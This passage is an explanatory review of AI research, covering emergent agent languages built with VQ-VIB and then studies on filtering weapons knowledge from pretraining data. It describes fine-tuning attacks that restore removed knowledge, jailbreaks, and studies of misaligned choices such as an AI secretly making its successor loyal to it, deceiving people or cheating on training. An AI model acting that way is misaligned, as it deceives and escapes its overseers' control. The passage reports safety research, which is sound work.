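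The researchers used the colour experiment to compare the agents' vocabularies with real languages. The World Color Survey records how speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialized societies name 330 colour chips. In the game, the speaker saw one of these chips, slightly blurred by noise, and the listener had to pick it out from a pair. The codebook had 330 prototypes, enough for a separate word for each chip. The agents' vocabulary grew coarser as the complexity weight rose, and the researchers matched each human language with the most similar vocabulary from this series.

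| Source of the colour vocabularies | Average difference from human languages | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot agents trained with the same three goals | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB trained for utility alone | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Theoretical optimum without a task | 0.18 | 0 |

Lower is better in both columns. Efficiency loss is the distance from the best possible trade-off between informativeness and complexity. The one-hot agents' languages were just as human-like as VQ-VIB's, so the resemblance comes from the training goals, not the prototypes. However, VQ-VIB's listeners picked the right colour more often at the same complexity.

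The prototypes also made the language easier to inspect. In the more complex vocabularies, the prototypes formed a ring in the order of the hues, with black and white in the middle. An earlier workshop version, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), measured how closely the distance between two messages correlated with the distance between their colours. The squared correlation was 0.97 for VQ-VIB agents and 0.76 for one-hot agents.

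The agents never saw a human colour word, but the colour coordinates came from a system designed to match human perception, and the researchers used a human-based estimate of how often each colour comes up. The comparison also picks the best match for each language from a series of vocabularies, so it shows that the agents can cover the range of human colour naming, but not that they can predict how a particular language will divide up the colours. Agents trained for utility alone produced a narrow range of vocabularies, which probably accounts for part of their poor score.

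### From colours to photographs and phrases

Colour is convenient to study because three numbers describe it almost completely. In 2024, Gualdoni and colleagues, including Tucker, Levy and Zaslavsky, applied VQ-VIB to photographs. They used 25,000 images of everyday scenes in which English speakers had named an object, and trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights. The speaker had to tell the listener which of two objects in a scene was the target. The researchers then compared the agents' vocabulary with the English names on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

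| Weights | Listener's accuracy | Difference from English | Resulting language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 0.84 | Suited to the game, with little stable meaning outside it |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | More than 1,500 words, where English speakers used about 400 |
| Complexity only | 58% | 0.99 | One word for everything |
| Best mix (0.5% utility, 98% informativeness, 1.5% complexity) | 72% | 0.55 | About as many words as English |

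As in the colour experiment, the most human-like language came from training on all three goals. But it was only slightly closer to English than a language trained for informativeness alone, and the researchers picked it out of 270 runs because it fitted English best. The listener was also much less accurate with it than with a language trained for utility alone. A developer who wants a readable language may have to accept worse performance on the task.

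Readability also depends on whether a person can reply. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, a 2022 workshop paper by the four creators of VQ-VIB, describes tests in which simulated English speakers addressed trained listeners through a translation. More complex agent languages worked better, but only until they matched the complexity of English.

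In all these games a message is a single word, so the VQ-VIB experiments don't measure whether agents can understand new combinations of familiar words, as people can when they first hear "blue triangle". Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, make this point about the 2022 paper and propose a remedy that also uses a codebook. They first train agents on groups of pictures that share one feature, such as different blue shapes, so that each codebook entry stands for one concept. The agents then describe new pictures by combining entries. Words and concepts matched perfectly on artificial objects and simple coloured shapes, but the matching score fell to 0.64 out of 1 on photographs. The researchers also had to set the length of each message in advance.

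*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines the same two techniques to shorten messages between robots with limited radio capacity. The agents succeeded in 38.8% of attempts using about 800 bits each time, compared with 35.2% and 2,800 bits for agents that communicated constantly. Although the aim was to save bandwidth, the 16 code words also correlated with recognizable topics such as avoiding obstacles.

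### Letting people choose the level of detail

VQ-VIB produces models ranging from coarse to detailed, and somebody has to choose between them. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) asked whether ordinary users could choose by looking at the prototypes. They trained a modified version of VQ-VIB to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, then gradually simplified it. The detailed models had several prototypes for some classes, including two for different kinds of handbag. In a very simple model, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses shared a single prototype.

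The researchers then gave the models a new task, sorting the same pictures into tops, shoes and everything else, with one labelled example of each. Models of medium complexity did best. The more detailed models had too many prototypes to learn about from three examples, and the simplest could no longer tell dresses, which belong under "everything else", from tops. At its best, the new version reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 55% for the original VQ-VIB and 40% for a standard method without prototypes.

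In a study, 80 participants each tried to pick the best of four models for this task. Of the people who saw pictures of the new version's prototypes, 55% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw only a graph of the model's reconstruction error. Guessing would give 25%, so the graph was misleading. Many people chose the model with the lowest error, which was too detailed. People who saw the original VQ-VIB's prototypes did not do significantly better than guessing.

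This is the most direct evidence in Tucker's design work that a readable network can help someone make a better decision, but it comes from groups of 20 people and one question about clothing. The benefit also depends on labelled data being scarce. With 50 labelled examples per class, taking the most detailed model worked almost as well as any other choice, so nobody needed to look at the prototypes.

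## Filtering weapons knowledge out of pretraining data, 2025 to 2026

Tucker's doctoral research dealt with how networks represent and communicate information, while the 2025 filtering study at Anthropic concerns what a model learns in the first place. The study does not specify each author's contribution.

### Why filter instead of unlearning?

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can try unlearning, changing the weights so that the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the next word of a weapons-related text less probable. Other methods locate the activations or weights that carry the knowledge and disrupt them.

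These methods often hide knowledge without deleting it, which is one reason Chen and colleagues preferred filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) later measured how easily the knowledge comes back. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried several ways of removing biology. They then fine-tuned each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens (words or word fragments) after a leading unlearning method, and 85 million when they had filtered out the biology articles before training.

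Chen and colleagues also contrast filtering with conditional training, which keeps harmful documents in the corpus but marks them with a special label. The model still learns the content, so a user might extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards.

### Scoring every document

The experiment had four steps:

1. A classifier gives every document in the corpus a score for harmfulness.
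2. The researchers remove all documents above a chosen threshold.
3. They draw the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that it has as many documents as the unfiltered one.
4. They pretrain two models from scratch, one on each corpus, and compare their test results.

Without the third step, the filtered model would have less to read, and a lower score might only reflect the smaller corpus.

The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, which used very different amounts of compute. The one that used the least searched for names from a list of worrying terms. Another learned which words and word pairs are typical of harmful documents. Two compared a language model specialized in CBRN text with an ordinary one, and flagged documents that the specialized model predicted much better. The approach that used the most compute was to prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, to judge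 each document against a written description of forbidden content. The researchers also fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples to make the same judgement.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without safety training answered questions from the weapons-knowledge test WMDP to produce harmful ones. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents flagged).

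Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model for the full scan. They also tried adding a second classifier to it. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step was counterproductive, because the resulting model scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than a model trained without filtering.

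That was surprising, since the prompted classifier had done better on the synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than a written prompt. The F1 scores are therefore a weak guide to how the filters perform on a real corpus.

Rarity makes real filtering harder too. Suppose 100 documents in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It will remove about 10,000 harmless documents, and only about 1% of what it removes will be harmful. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of material the filter was meant to remove. This is good evidence about precision, but it doesn't show how much harmful text the filter missed.

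### The main result

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to such weapons but not dangerous in itself, and each has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. The researchers compared the two margins over guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

Filtering thus removed a third of the margin, the "33%" in the study's summary. The score fell by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each score. If these are standard errors, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction in the margin could be from about 22% to 44%.

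They also tested five harmless abilities: prose, code, general knowledge, natural science and mathematics. Natural science was the most demanding check, because chemistry and biology are close to what the filter removes and an overly aggressive filter hurt them most. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, none of the five dropped significantly. Filtering lowered the mathematics score at some thresholds and raised it at others. These swings are probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why removing weapons text should improve mathematics, but a test that noisy could also miss a small loss.

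The result is real but narrow. The unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so filtering could remove little measurable knowledge, and the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly. The researchers also picked the threshold from a curve of results. Choosing the best-looking point tends to make a method look better than it is, so a new pair of models might show a somewhat worse trade-off.

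O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Both of Anthropic's models scored well below that on the questions they answered, so a modest score may reflect test-taking tricks as much as knowledge.

Even a good written test is weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to carry out the answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A fall of 2.9 points on WMDP therefore cannot be converted into a reduction in danger.

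The trial does not prove that later models are harmless, though. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared the same month, dealt with this problem.

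O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched for about 6,000 terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged in the last stage of training. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, while the filtered models scored close to chance on a harder version without a list of answers to compare. General abilities barely changed, though EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, mentions a slight loss of general knowledge with the strictest filter in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*.

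The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, from the same collection that the WMDP questions draw on. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

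This is much stronger evidence for filtering than the Anthropic result, but the protection has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which many people could afford. An attacker's main obstacle is finding hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text. EleutherAI therefore uses the term "resistance" instead of "robustness", and expects that enough good data would restore the knowledge.

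### Looking up what the filter removed

A model that can search the web may not need to have learned dangerous information in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but when the prompt included the relevant abstract, they could use facts they had not learned in training and did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

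O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same information a model finds with a search tool, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when the answer is on one readable page, as it was in their test, but less so when the material is technical and scattered over many papers. An agent that finds the papers, combines them and explains them step by step gives a novice much more than a search engine does, and agents have become far better at this since 2025.

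The objection also affects how useful filtering is to a company that runs its own models. The company needs a safeguard, such as a classifier that monitors conversations, to stop a model from using search results to help build a weapon. If the safeguard works well, it should also stop the model from passing on what it learned in pretraining, and filtering becomes a backup. Filtering is still useful if someone steals the weights or defeats the monitoring, provided they don't also have the documents that were filtered out.

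Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use dangerous text in the prompt, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such text. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise recommends several layers of protection, though it ranks filtering among the most durable defences available.

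A filtered model can still read dangerous material that it hasn't memorized. This is also useful, because a company could connect the model to a specialist database only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Filtering text about AI misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues end by proposing to use filtering against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers could remove research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people, sabotage work or cheat on its training, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They hope this would make the model both less able and less inclined to misbehave.

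O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. They base this partly on tests of models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered unsafe web pages, rewrote others in a safer form, added examples of refusals and labelled the remaining harmful text. Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. But the variants of a filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues tested did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

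*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Anthropic's proposal. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text about AI and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it. For some scenarios, the researchers had generated training documents about AI systems in similar situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

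| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which is evidence that it can affect a model's tendencies. Adding good examples helped far more, even though they made up only about 1% of the training data. The difference persisted after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Average performance on general tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

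In one result, however, the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly did better than the unfiltered model after both had the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has already been trained on many examples of it.

The experiment tests only part of the proposal. The filter removed most discussion of AI, including science fiction, whereas Chen and colleagues had in mind research papers on specific strategies. The hypothetical scenarios measured what the models chose, not whether they had become worse at deception or sabotage.

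### Finer filters and removable parameters

Later researchers have mostly tried to make filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document, so a useful article with one dangerous paragraph could mostly stay in the training data. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

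They also found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. This trend is encouraging, but it compares filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. Roland and colleagues, who found a similar trend, point out that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subject than smaller filtered ones. As models grow, a filtered model could therefore fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size and still become more dangerous.

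The classifier also makes mistakes. The whole model learns from any unwanted document the classifier misses, and larger models may learn more from each one. Shilov and colleagues, who include Nina Panickssery from the 2025 filtering study, tried to limit the effect of such mistakes by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights. The researchers switch those weights off when the model trains on documents labelled as safe, so it learns to work without them. Documents with no clear label can change any weights, but what the model learns from unlabelled biology tends to collect in the reserved part. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

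This removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. The model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, the same as a model trained with a strict filter.

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a modular design that develops the same idea. In their main experiment, one training run with four removable modules (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code) could replace several separately filtered models. When they removed the labels from half of the data, the modular design also isolated the dangerous subjects much better than filtering did. However, they measured only how well the models predict text, and had not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant.

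Another approach combines filtering with unlearning during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the corpus and interrupted training with rounds of gradient ascent against medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

None of these methods solves the problem of overlapping knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes among its open questions whether a model can learn dangerous abilities from harmless documents, and whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

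### What developers say they use

Companies publish little about their filtering. OpenAI, one of the more specific, said it filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But EleutherAI notes that no company has explained how much data it removes or what effect this has.

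Anthropic's recent documents are vaguer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which could equally refer to a weapons filter or to removing spam. The card does not include pretraining filtering among its listed protections against the model helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It lists five: classifiers that monitor use in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, plans for a rapid response, and security against theft of the weights.

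Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, but it has not used the modular alternative in any production model and is not sure it ever will. For now, it controls access to dangerous knowledge from outside the model. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, differ only in their safeguards. Their weights are identical, so Fable 5.1 contains the same dangerous knowledge as Mythos 5.1.
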